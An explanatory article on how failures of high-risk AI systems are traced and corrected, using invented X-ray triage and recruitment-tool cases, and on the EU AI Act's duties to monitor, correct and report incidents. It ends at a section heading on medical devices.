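# Root cause analysis and corrective action for high-risk AI systems in use

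## How a failure is traced to its causes and corrected

Root cause analysis is a structured investigation of how a failure happened and what would prevent another. A root cause is a condition that contributed to the failure and whose removal would prevent a repeat or make one less likely. Most failures have several. Corrective action is the change that removes such a condition. Both practices developed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Health care adopted them in the late 1990s, and most health systems now require a root cause analysis after a serious adverse event, according to *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*, a case study of one such investigation.

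Two organisations usually share the work of tracing and correcting failures in a high-risk AI system, meaning one whose failure can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, perhaps a hospital or an employer, uses it. They need each other because the provider can inspect the model but rarely meets the people it affects, while the deployer meets those people every day but usually cannot change the model.

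In an invented example, a provider supplies hospitals with a tool that scores each new chest X-ray for signs of an urgent condition, such as a collapsed lung, and moves high-scoring scans to the top of the radiologists' queue. One hospital takes about 200 urgent scans a month, 160 by day on fixed scanners and 40 by night on portable scanners that staff wheel to the bedside. Radiologists eventually read every scan, so the hospital can count the urgent ones that the tool failed to flag, usually 2 in 100. In March, the hospital's engineers install new software on the portable scanners that removes noise and sharpens edges. The radiologists like the new images, but the tool's model, which the provider trained on the older kind, begins to score many of them too low.

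### From signal to containment

One morning in April, a radiologist opens an unflagged scan from the night before and finds a collapsed lung that has gone unnoticed for five hours. The patient recovers, and the radiologist files a report. That report is a signal, which is an observation that something may be wrong. Signals also come from complaints, staff who override a system unusually often, and post-market monitoring, which is the provider's systematic collection of data on how its product performs in use.

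Someone then has to decide whether the signal deserves an investigation. Organisations tend to argue about this when they decide ad hoc, so they set triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that require a named person to take the next step. There are four kinds of trigger.

The oldest and simplest trigger for an analysis is a single severe event. New York State, for example, requires hospitals to carry out a root cause analysis after any occurrence on its list of serious reportable events, and the EU's AI Act imposes its own duties after a "serious incident". The weakness of this trigger is that someone has to be harmed first, but in the invented case the patient went home.

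A rate that crosses a limit can reveal a problem that no single case would, but the limit must be set carefully, because a tool that misses 2 urgent scans in 100 will miss a few in any month. Suppose the hospital sets its limit at 4 in 100. If it counts weekly, over about 50 urgent scans, three misses break the limit. Chance alone would produce three or more in about one week in thirteen, so staff would investigate about four false alarms a year. If it counts monthly, over 200 scans, chance would break the limit only about once in four years. If there were ten misses in April, the alarm would almost certainly be real, but the hospital would have waited a month for it. Control charts, a standard tool for separating real shifts from chance variation, manage the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

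Whether an estimated risk is too high depends on how bad an outcome could be and how likely it is. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a set of guidelines for hospitals from an American non-profit body, recommends a matrix with agreed levels of severity and probability and a fixed response for each cell. For a near miss, the scorer enters the worst plausible outcome rather than the actual one. A collapsed lung that goes unread for five hours can kill, so the April case qualifies. Near misses also matter because, by the Foundation's figures, they occur 10 to 300 times as often as the injuries they foreshadow. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a similar formula for AI systems, in which risk is roughly the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. It cautions that most failures of AI agents, which are systems that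 act through software tools, are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average taken over the common failures can mislead.

Loss of conformity with stated requirements is a trigger that requires neither harm nor an estimate. In its instructions, the provider lists the scanner software on which it has tested the tool and promises that the tool will flag at least 97 in 100 urgent scans. The new scanner software is not on the list, so this trigger could have fired on the day of the installation in March if anyone had checked. The reasoning behind the trigger, which Pan and colleagues give, is that evidence of reliability no longer holds when the configuration or conditions in which it was collected change materially.

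Triage, the sorting of signals by urgency, should be quick. The National Patient Safety Foundation says one person should score an event within 72 hours, arguing that a committee is unnecessary if the scoring matrix is well made. It also cites recommendations that the whole review take no more than 30 to 45 days.

Containment is an immediate measure that limits harm while the cause is still unknown. Here the hospital switches off the tool's sorting for portable scans, and the night radiologist reads them in order of arrival. The drawback is that urgent scans the tool would have caught are no longer moved ahead in the queue. Investigators in hospitals also set aside the equipment involved. For software, the equivalent is to save a copy of the exact model version, settings, images and logs, which the next update may otherwise overwrite.

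### Why AI complicates the search

Unlike the cracked valve, the X-ray case has no broken part to find. The scanners produce better pictures, the model computes its scores as its developers intended, and the radiologists work through the queue in the order shown on their screens. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, regards this as the normal form of software accident. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she writes that software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in its surroundings. Pan and colleagues give an AI example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

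Even before March, the model would have missed some night scans, so nobody can say whether the new scanner software caused the miss for a particular patient. Investigators have to reason from groups of cases, which requires knowing how many scans the tool handled as well as how many it missed. Pan and colleagues complain that AI incident reports seldom record how many cases the system handled, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

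The failure also has many possible causes. The images may have changed, as they did here. Pan and colleagues list new sensors among the typical causes of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its developers used to build it. The provider may have released a new model. The serving software, which resizes each image and passes it to the model, may have a bug. Someone may have raised the alert threshold, the score above which the tool flags a scan. The interface may show the flag where nobody looks. Radiologists may have learned to leave unflagged scans until morning. A supplier, such as a cloud company whose code the tool calls, may have changed something without telling anyone. Several of these can be true at once, and each would produce the same late scan.

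### Four methods of investigation

Five whys is the easiest method to learn. The team states the failure, asks why it happened, and then asks why about each answer. Why did the patient wait five hours? The tool had not flagged the scan. Why did the tool not flag it? The scan's score fell below the threshold. Why was the score too low? The image did not resemble the provider's training images. Why was the image different? The hospital had changed the scanner software. Why did nobody test the tool after that change? The hospital's form for approving equipment changes has no line for software that reads the images.

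That last answer is useful and took only ten minutes to reach. But a colleague who began by asking why the radiologist had not opened the scan would have reasoned just as soundly to night staffing. Five whys produces one chain of causes and gives no reason to prefer it to another. The World Health Organization and England's National Health Service both promote the method, yet *The problem with ‘5 whys’* (Card, 2016) finds that its popularity does not rest on evidence that it works.

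Change analysis starts from the fact that the tool used to perform well. The team lists everything that differs between the good period and the bad one, then tests which differences matter. Leveson's rationale is that accidents usually follow a change in a system or its environment, planned or unplanned. In the X-ray case, the team finds three changes. The provider raised the alert threshold slightly in February to reduce false alarms. In March, the scanner software changed and a new night rota began in the same week.

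The team runs an experiment to separate the effects of the two March changes. Dates cannot distinguish them, and neither can a comparison of portable with fixed scanners, because this hospital uses portable scanners only at night, when its patients are sicker. The scanners store raw exposures, so the team takes 400 urgent ones from before March, processes each with the old and the new software, and runs the tool on both sets. The tool misses 8 of the images processed with the old software and 68 of those processed with the new. The patients, model and threshold are the same in both runs, so the scanner software is the cause of the difference. Restoring January's threshold reduces the 68 misses to 55 but barely changes the 8. The higher threshold did little harm until the images changed, but it is still a contributing cause, and a five-whys analysis would have missed it.

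A fault tree works downward from the harm. At the top stands the event to prevent: an urgent scan that the tool fails to flag and that no radiologist opens within the hospital's target of an hour. Below it the analyst draws the events that could produce it. An OR gate joins events any one of which is enough, and an AND gate joins events that must occur together. Here there is one AND gate with two branches. Since March the model misses 5 urgent scans in 100 over the whole day, a probability of 0.05, and radiologists open 1 urgent scan in 10 late, a probability of 0.1. If the two are independent, the analyst multiplies:

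0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

That is one scan a month at this hospital. The general rule is different, however. The probability of both events is the probability of a miss multiplied by the probability of a late review *given* a miss, and the second number need not be 0.1. Night is a shared cause. It is when the hospital uses the portable scanners, and also when a single radiologist covers the building. Suppose that at night, which accounts for a fifth of urgent scans, the model misses 0.17 of them and radiologists open 0.34 late, while by day the figures are 0.02 and 0.04. The overall averages are still 0.05 and 0.1. But the probability of both is now

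(0.2 × 0.17 × 0.34) + (0.8 × 0.02 × 0.04) ≈ 0.012

or more than twice the first answer. Even this is too kind, because the tool sets the order of the queue, so a missed scan drops towards the bottom and a late reading becomes likelier for that very reason. The ceiling is 0.05, which the hospital would reach if radiologists opened every missed scan late. Leveson notes that such common-mode failures can defeat redundancy in general, and Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI components without evidence that they fail independently. In experiments that they cite, AI agents built on the same model often failed together. "A human checks the output" is often an AND gate of this kind, and providers should measure how often the human catches the system's own mistakes before they multiply anything.

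Fault trees are also limited to failures that somebody has thought of as failures. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) instead treats safety as a matter of control. Each part of an organisation, from a valve controller to a ministry, acts on the part below it based on assumptions about that part's condition, and relies on feedback to keep those assumptions accurate. An accident means that these controls together allowed the system to enter a dangerous state, so the investigator asks why the control at each layer was inadequate. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the opening step with the crash of Comair flight 5191 at Lexington. The analyst names the hazard, an aircraft operating on the wrong runway, and the constraint that should have prevented it, then investigates why the control structure did not enforce that constraint.

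Leveson's main example, which resembles the X-ray case, is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas. An automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, although every protective device worked as designed. The operators had added heat when there was already too much, but they had no training in start-ups, no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and incorrect work instructions. Everyone at the plant believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst because tests had once shown this. The catalyst's composition had since changed, but nobody had repeated the tests, and similar incidents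 at other Shell sites had not corrected the belief. Inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents.

Asking the same questions about each layer of the X-ray case reveals things that the other methods missed. The radiologists let unflagged scans wait because doing so had been nearly safe for two years. The hospital's engineers thought a scanner update concerned only them and the scanner's manufacturer. The provider monitored the share of scans flagged across all its customers, so a problem on one hospital's night shift didn't show in the average. None of these people was careless, so reminding them to take more care would change very little.

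CAST takes more skill and time than the other three methods, and the evidence for it is still thin. In an MIT thesis, *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, a hospital safety team newly trained in CAST analysed a single incident. The team identified the actions of frontline staff as well as unsafe decisions by the department's managers and the reasons for those decisions. It learned more than the conventional analysis had shown.

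### The record in hospitals

Health care has used root cause analysis on a large scale for longer than anyone has used it on AI, and the results are discouraging. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) describe eight faults in the practice, beginning with its name. "Root cause" implies a single cause, and investigators who look for one tend to write a simple linear story instead of explaining how several conditions acted together. Techniques such as five whys and timelines encourage this. Teams then settle for weak remedies, such as reminders, and leave poorly designed technology unchanged. In one hospital the paper describes, a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation after an assistant brought a second lens into the room and the double check failed. The hospital responded with a training programme, better documentation, a poster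 and a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens. A year later another patient received the wrong lens, this time one the surgeon had chosen.

Another of the eight faults is that an internal investigation tends to assign the hospital the share of responsibility that belongs to contributors it does not control, such as equipment suppliers. This applies directly to AI, because a deployer that investigates alone can rewrite its own procedures but cannot retrain the provider's model.

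The best-known figures come from *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017). The paper covers all 302 root cause analyses that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State carried out between 2001 and 2008 on events it had to report to the state. The hospital's teams had proposed solutions in 106 of them. Reviewers sorted these solutions by type, with a third reader resolving disagreements, and counted 499, an average of 4.7 for each of the 106 analyses. (The paper's abstract gives 731, but the percentages fit 499.) The most common types were training (20.0%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcement of existing policy (15.2%). Changes to information technology made up 4.6%, and changes to the physical environment 4.8%.

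Later authors cite the study as showing that most of the solutions were weak. Training and policy reminders together make up only 35%, and the total narrowly passes half if new policies (8.8%) and the counselling of individual staff (6.8%) are also counted as weak. Kellogg and colleagues attribute repeated events to the quality of the solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Surgical teams left an object inside a patient 25 times in the eight years, despite an analysis each time, while the hospital performed some 35,000 operations a year. Without yearly rates, or a comparable hospital that did no analyses, nobody can tell whether the analyses reduced the number of such events. The study does show which solutions investigators tend to propose when nobody asks them for stronger ones. *Our first review*, which covers public hospitals in Hong Kong, similarly found that where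 the root cause was staff behaviour, the usual recommendation was to share the incident at a meeting or to re-educate the people involved.

### Correction, check and notice

CAST addresses the criticism that investigators look for a single cause. The National Patient Safety Foundation addressed the problem of weak remedies, which is why its guidelines add "action" to the procedure's name. The guidelines rank corrective actions higher the less they rely on people remembering to do the right thing, using a scheme that the US Department of Veterans Affairs modeled on older worker safety rules in 2001. Under the guidelines, every review should produce at least one action from the top two levels. Weaker actions are acceptable as stopgaps or as support for stronger ones.

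| Strength | Examples in the guidelines | Equivalent for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Connectors that fit only the right tube; simpler processes; standard equipment | The tool will not sort images from scanner software that the provider has not tested |
| Intermediate | Software changes; redundancy; more staff; checklists | A model retrained on the new images; a second night radiologist; a new line on the change form |
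| Weaker | Double checks; warnings; new policies; training | A memo telling night staff not to rely on the tool for portable scans |

Retraining the model is the repair most engineers would think of first, but it ranks only in the middle because it is a software change. That ranking seems right, since a retrained model would handle this scanner update but might fail on the next one, whereas blocking untested scanner software would prevent this whole class of failure. The block is also a software change, so the category matters less than the underlying test of whether the action still works when everyone has forgotten about it. The ranking is based on long engineering experience. Kellogg and colleagues knew of no trial of root cause analysis or the solutions it produces, and Peerally and colleagues mention a hierarchy of controls as something that health care might evaluate.

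In the invented case, the provider installs the block first, then retrains the model and lowers the threshold. An effectiveness check then tests whether the failure has stopped and whether the repair has introduced a new one. The National Patient Safety Foundation distinguishes process measures, which confirm that someone carried out the action, from outcome measures, which show whether it worked, and it wants a named person and a date for each. Here, confirming that the new model is running at all sites is a process measure, and the miss rate on portable scans is the outcome measure. With only 40 urgent night scans a month, a useless repair would leave about seven misses and a complete one about one, so one month of data is enough to tell them apart. A partial repair that left the rate at 4 in 100 would take far longer to detect, because even over a whole year it would produce about 19 misses,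 against 10 for a complete one. The check must also cover false alarms, which a lower threshold will increase.

An apparent improvement can result from a faulty statistical assumption. Pan and colleagues reanalysed companies' reports of each time a self-driving car left autonomous mode during testing in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. The evidence for this trend was suggestive under the simplest model, which assumes that events occur independently. But the events were clustered, and once the analysis allowed for this, the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

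Reliability engineers run the whole sequence as an ongoing process called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). Quality standards for medical devices require a similar procedure called CAPA (corrective and preventive action). Each failure enters a common record with its cause, the repair and the result, and the record stays open until a check confirms that the repair worked. Pan and colleagues adapt this process to AI by treating a retrained model or a tightened permission as a repair. They also log the version of the model and its tools with every failure, so that an analyst can compare failure rates before and after each change. Hospitals often don't complete the process. Peerally and colleagues report estimates that hospitals carry out 45% to 70% of recommended actions and have few incentives to follow up the rest.

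The last step is to notify deployers. The provider tells every hospital that uses the tool which scanner software was involved, what the tool did with the images, what has changed in the new version, how to test it on local scans, and what to do until it arrives. Hospitals that installed the scanner update in the spring need to review past cases, in case a missed scan delayed someone's treatment. Those that have not yet installed it can keep the old scanner software until the new model is running. For them, the repair counts as preventive action because the failure has not happened there.

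## The EU AI Act: when providers must investigate, correct and notify

The hospital in the X-ray example chose its own triggers for action. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a provider or deployer to act when a system presents too great a risk, doesn't meet the Act's requirements, or contributes to a serious incident. The Act sets no limit on failure rates, so providers still have to set their own. A July 2026 amendment postponed most of the duties to December 2027 or August 2028, and commentators disagree about whether the duties to monitor systems and report incidents already apply.

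### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a safety law listed in the Act's Annex I and requires assessment by an outside body. This includes many medical devices and some lifts and toys. The second is when the provider intends the system for a use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons. The provider cannot exempt a system that profiles people, so a tool that scores job applicants stays high-risk.

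The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the product category. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The omnibus also moved machinery into the group of products, including cars and aircraft, that the Act leaves almost entirely to other safety laws. A driverless car can therefore contain high-risk AI without its maker having any of the duties below.

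### From monitoring to correction

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as the system is in use. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the provider uses them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The provider sets out its methods in a monitoring plan. The Commission was originally to prescribe a binding template for that plan, but under the omnibus it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This change leaves providers freer to fit the plan to their own organisation, and leaves them to decide how large a drop in performance should trigger an investigation.

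Under Article 26, deployers must also monitor the system, following the provider's instructions, pass relevant information back to the provider, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale).

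Article 79 uses the product-law definition of "risk", which is the potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. No one needs to have been harmed, so a near miss like the one in April can be enough. But the duty to warn and suspend in Article 26 covers only use that follows the instructions. The hospital was running the tool on images from scanner software that the provider had not tested, which was arguably outside the instructions. If so, the hospital would have to rely on its general duty to share monitoring information.

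*Article 20* of the Act requires a provider with reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform distributors and deployers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means that systems deployers already have are returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the provider learns that the system presents a risk, it must also immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

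The duty to correct applies even before the investigation ends, which allows for containment in the meantime. Unlike the National Patient Safety Foundation's guidelines, Article 20 does not rank remedies by strength. It also does not require an effectiveness check, although monitoring under Article 72 should reveal a failure that continues.

A provider often cannot find the cause alone because it bought the faulty component from a supplier. Article 25 requires the provider and supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended article does not list what the agreement must contain, so a prudent provider would ask for notice of every model change, access to old versions and prompt warning of faults. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models, whose makers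 also have separate duties under the Act.

Under a different rule in Article 25, a company that turns another company's system into a high-risk one, for example by changing its purpose, becomes the provider. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a conversion. The omnibus made breaches of both rules punishable by fines, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

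### Reporting a serious incident

The Act's fixed reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

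The harm must have happened, so a near miss can set off Articles 20 and 26 but not an incident report.

According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most. The 15 days run from the moment the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days and a suspected link is enough to require a report. The limit is two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means an unlawful practice that harms the shared interests of people in several member states.

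The start of the reporting period is less clear than its length. Article 73 could mean that the period starts when a hospital or employer learns of the incident, even if nobody has told the provider. The reporting duty is also circular, because an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, and the investigation that establishes this comes after the report. An incomplete first report helps with both problems. The Act expressly allows a provider to file one and complete it later, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out. Article 73 gives no deadline for the complete version.

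Under Article 73, providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices, so if a patient died after the X-ray tool missed a scan, the provider would report the death through the medical device system. Under the omnibus, some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly where the same company or group of companies makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

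| Event | Who must act | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is in use | Provider | Throughout its life | Collect and analyse performance data (Article 72) |
| Use as instructed may present a risk | Deployer | Without undue delay | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority; suspend use (26) |
| Deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer | Immediately | Inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority (26) |
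| Provider has reason to think the system does not conform | Provider | Immediately | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall; inform distributors and deployers (20) |
| Provider learns that the system presents a risk | Provider | Immediately | Investigate causes with the reporting deployer; inform the authority (20) |
| Serious incident | Provider | Once a link is reasonably likely; at most 15 days | Report; then investigate, assess the risk and correct (73) |
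| Serious incident with a death | Provider | On suspicion of a link; at most 10 days | The same |
| Widespread infringement, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider | Immediately; at most 2 days | The same |
| An investigation would alter the system and could affect later evaluation of the causes | Provider | Before the alteration | Inform the authority (73) |
| Authority receives an incident report | Authority | 7 days | Take appropriate measures (73) |
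| Authority finds that a risky system does not comply | Provider or other responsible company | The authority's deadline; at most 15 working days | Correct, withdraw or recall (79) |

The last row comes from Article 79. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements, even if no one has reported an incident. If the system fails the evaluation, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company must then correct every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU. If it does not, the authority can restrict or ban the system on the national market or have it recalled, and must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other states must take equivalent steps.

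### What counts as causing harm

The Act does not specify how strong the link between system and harm must be. It required the Commission to publish guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission issued a draft on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. No final version had appeared when the omnibus was published in late July 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The draft is not binding, and several of its lists still end in empty brackets.

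Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a malfunction causes harm if the harm, in the form it took, would probably not have occurred without it. The X-ray experiment shows how a provider could apply this test to cases it cannot settle one by one. Misses rose from 8 to 68 with the new scanner software, so the update accounts for about 60 of the 68 misses (88%) and was probably the reason for any given one. More generally, if a fault adds failures without preventing any, it is the probable cause of any given failure when it has more than doubled the failure rate.

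Indirect causes count as well, even when a person makes the final decision. The Commission's examples include a faulty image analysis that leads a physician to a harmful diagnosis, a wrong credit score that leads a lender to refuse a loan, and a recruitment tool that discards qualified candidates because of gender or ethnicity before any human sees them. But the Commission would exclude incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use or from users' unexpected errors. Providers could apply this exclusion too readily. For example, a provider that attributed the late X-ray readings to user error on the first day would not carry out the investigation that showed otherwise.

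The draft also raises the threshold for reporting infringements of fundamental rights. The Act uses the word "serious" for the other three kinds of harm but not for this one. The Commission nevertheless wants reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale", because authorities might otherwise receive too many reports that need no action. A recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender or ethnicity would qualify, but one unlawful rejection probably would not. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious, and "large scale" is also vague.

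The draft includes a page on how to recognise an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which a provider must report within two days. But it later limits reports about AI in critical infrastructure to violations of fundamental rights, because operators already report disruptions under other laws. The two passages can be reconciled through the Act's wording, which gives the exemption only to providers that are themselves subject to equivalent rules. A software company outside those rules would still have to report within two days.

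### Preserving evidence while fixing the fault

Article 20 requires immediate correction, but a correction can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Article 73 therefore requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider does not need their permission, and the article sets no waiting period.

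Read literally, this covers only alterations made during an investigation, so a provider might argue that it doesn't cover repairs. The Commission's draft would rule out that argument by treating any change that could harm the assessment as an alteration. Its examples include software updates and configuration changes to components involved in the incident, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. Under the draft, a provider would have to give notice before making almost any useful repair to a faulty model.

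Even so, the two duties rarely have to conflict. A deployer can stop using a tool without altering it. Within a day, the provider can save an exact copy of the model, settings and logs, notify the authority and repair the live system.

Preserving evidence is harder when nobody can copy the system, perhaps because an outside supplier hosts the model and has already replaced the old version. The provider should then disable the system before trying to repair it, since disabling also satisfies Article 20 and leaves more of the evidence intact. Providers should secure access to old versions in the supplier contract, because it is too late to ask once a version has been replaced.

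A provider may also have no authority to notify. In mid-2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a few countries, including Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, had formally named a contact point, and several others had yet to appoint authorities.

### A recruitment tool in 2028

An invented case shows how the deadlines interact. In January 2028, after the postponed duties for recruitment systems have begun, a Danish provider launches a tool that reads job applications and passes the best to a recruiter. Employers in several countries buy it. On Monday 3 April the provider releases an update.

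On Monday 8 May, an Irish employer runs the monthly check recommended in the instructions. In March the tool passed 30% of men and 30% of women. Since the update it has passed 30% of 1,000 men and 18% of 1,000 women, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The employer switches the tool off, saves the applications and logs, and informs the provider and the Irish authority the same day. Under the Commission's draft, the employer would have 24 hours to inform them. If the provider had not answered within another 24 hours, the employer would have had to take over the provider's reporting duties.

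On 9 May the provider copies the April version with its settings and logs. It then tells the Irish authority that it is about to restore the March version for every customer, and restores it that evening. A week's delay would have kept about 24 more women from being put before a recruiter at this employer alone. On 10 May the provider files an incomplete first report, which gives the version, the dates and the size of the gap, and says that the provider does not yet know the cause. The authority now has until 17 May to take appropriate measures.

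To find the cause, the provider runs the 1,000 women's applications through both versions. The March version passes 300 of them. The April version passes only 180 of those 300 and none of the others, so the update caused 120 women to fail. The provider then edits copies of those 120 applications to close any gaps in employment, and the April version passes 110 of them. The April version had learned to favour unbroken careers, which penalised women who had taken time out to raise children. The provider's release test had compared the two versions' overall accuracy but not their pass rates for men and women.

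Without the saved version, the provider would have known that the tool rejected 820 women and that about 120 of them would otherwise have passed, but not which 120. The probability that the update caused any one woman's rejection would then be about 15%, far too low to say that it probably did, even though the update clearly harmed the women as a group. With both versions, the provider can tell the employer exactly which applications to reconsider.

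On 15 May the provider finds the same gap at customers in France and Spain. The incident may now be a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days instead of 15. The deadline would then move from 23 May to 17 May if the two days run from this discovery, or to 10 May, which has already passed, if they run from the employer's first awareness. It is also uncertain whether biased hiring harms "collective interests", since the Commission's examples are public health, the environment and democratic institutions. The early incomplete report protects the provider in Ireland under any of these readings, but each authority receives reports of incidents in its own country, so the French and Spanish authorities need their own reports at once.

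The provider adds a test that blocks any release with markedly different pass rates for men and women. It tells every employer which version was at fault and between which dates, and how to find the affected applications. In June it compares pass rates again as an effectiveness check. Articles 20, 26 and 73 do not require anyone to tell the 120 women.

### When the duties begin

The omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 20, 25 and 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Articles 72, 73 and 79 are in Chapter IX, which the omnibus did not postpone, and the Act's general starting date remains 2 August 2026.

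On a literal reading, providers have had to monitor their systems and report serious incidents since August. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives that date, but its *Article 20* page gives the later dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* goes further and describes the duties for most Annex I products as brought forward. The Act originally delayed the classification of those products "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027. The omnibus replaced that phrase with a list of three sections that does not include monitoring and reporting.

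Other accounts treat all the high-risk duties as postponed. *The EU AI Act* (2026), from the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, gives the later dates for the obligations of providers and deployers without singling out Articles 72 and 73. So does the announcement of the political deal in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The legal argument for this view is that monitoring and reporting duties bind providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not yet apply. The requirements that providers are supposed to monitor compliance with do not yet apply either.

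Two passages in the omnibus support the later dates. Article 111(2), as amended, applies the Act to a high-risk system already on the market before Chapter III takes effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This rule covers nearly every system now on sale, so Article 73 would apply to almost no systems before December 2027. The new September 2027 deadline for guidance on monitoring plans also makes sense only if most providers need a plan by that December.

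The later dates seem more likely to be right, but the Commission's published texts do not settle which dates apply. Its 2025 notice, issued before the omnibus existed, gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, and its current page for Article 73 gives no date. A provider that already monitors its systems loses little by reporting a serious incident now.

Article 111(2) also gives providers an incentive not to redesign a faulty system. Once one unit of a system is lawfully on the market, the provider can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A provider that traces a failure to the system's basic design and rebuilds it could therefore have to comply with the whole Act, while one that only adds a warning would not.

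### What incident records show about monitoring

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure how far providers already do what Articles 72 and 73 require. They started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 after removing scams, misinformation and other cases with little bearing on the question. They used a program to search the reports and the database's labels for signs that someone had met each legal duty. In 77.1% of the incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires, and in 82.9% of those to which Article 73 seemed relevant, it found no evidence of a report to an authority.

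These figures are based on what journalists and others wrote about the incidents. A news story about a biased hiring tool may not mention the provider's monitoring data, which are kept in internal files, or its incident reports, which go to authorities who need not publish them. The program looked for keywords, and Mumtaz and colleagues leave a comparison with expert judgement to future work. They separate "non-compliant" from "insufficient evidence" in their coding, but a later table lists continuous monitoring as absent in 90.6% of incidents, which appears to combine the two. The incidents also happened around the world, nearly all before any of these duties could have applied.

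The database also over-represents failures that providers did not catch. Suppose half of providers monitor their systems and half do not, and each group has 500 failures. If monitoring catches 80% of failures before outsiders notice, 100 failures from the monitored group become public, along with all 500 from the other group. Five in six public incidents would then come from unmonitored systems, although those systems had only half of the failures.

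Mumtaz and colleagues give most weight to a comparison between incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring and incidents that outsiders found. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, and 87.5% of those showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, against 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. But the program used the method of detection as one of its signs of compliance, so part of the gap comes from how compliance was measured. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses many incidents that companies resolved privately.

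Despite that bias, the count of who noticed the failures is more useful than the compliance scores. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts exposed 456 of these failures. A provider that watches only its own performance data would have missed many of the signals these people had, so its monitoring plan needs a way to receive complaints from people who are not its customers, such as rejected job applicants.

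## Medical devices: corrective action rules and the TruDi surgical navigation system

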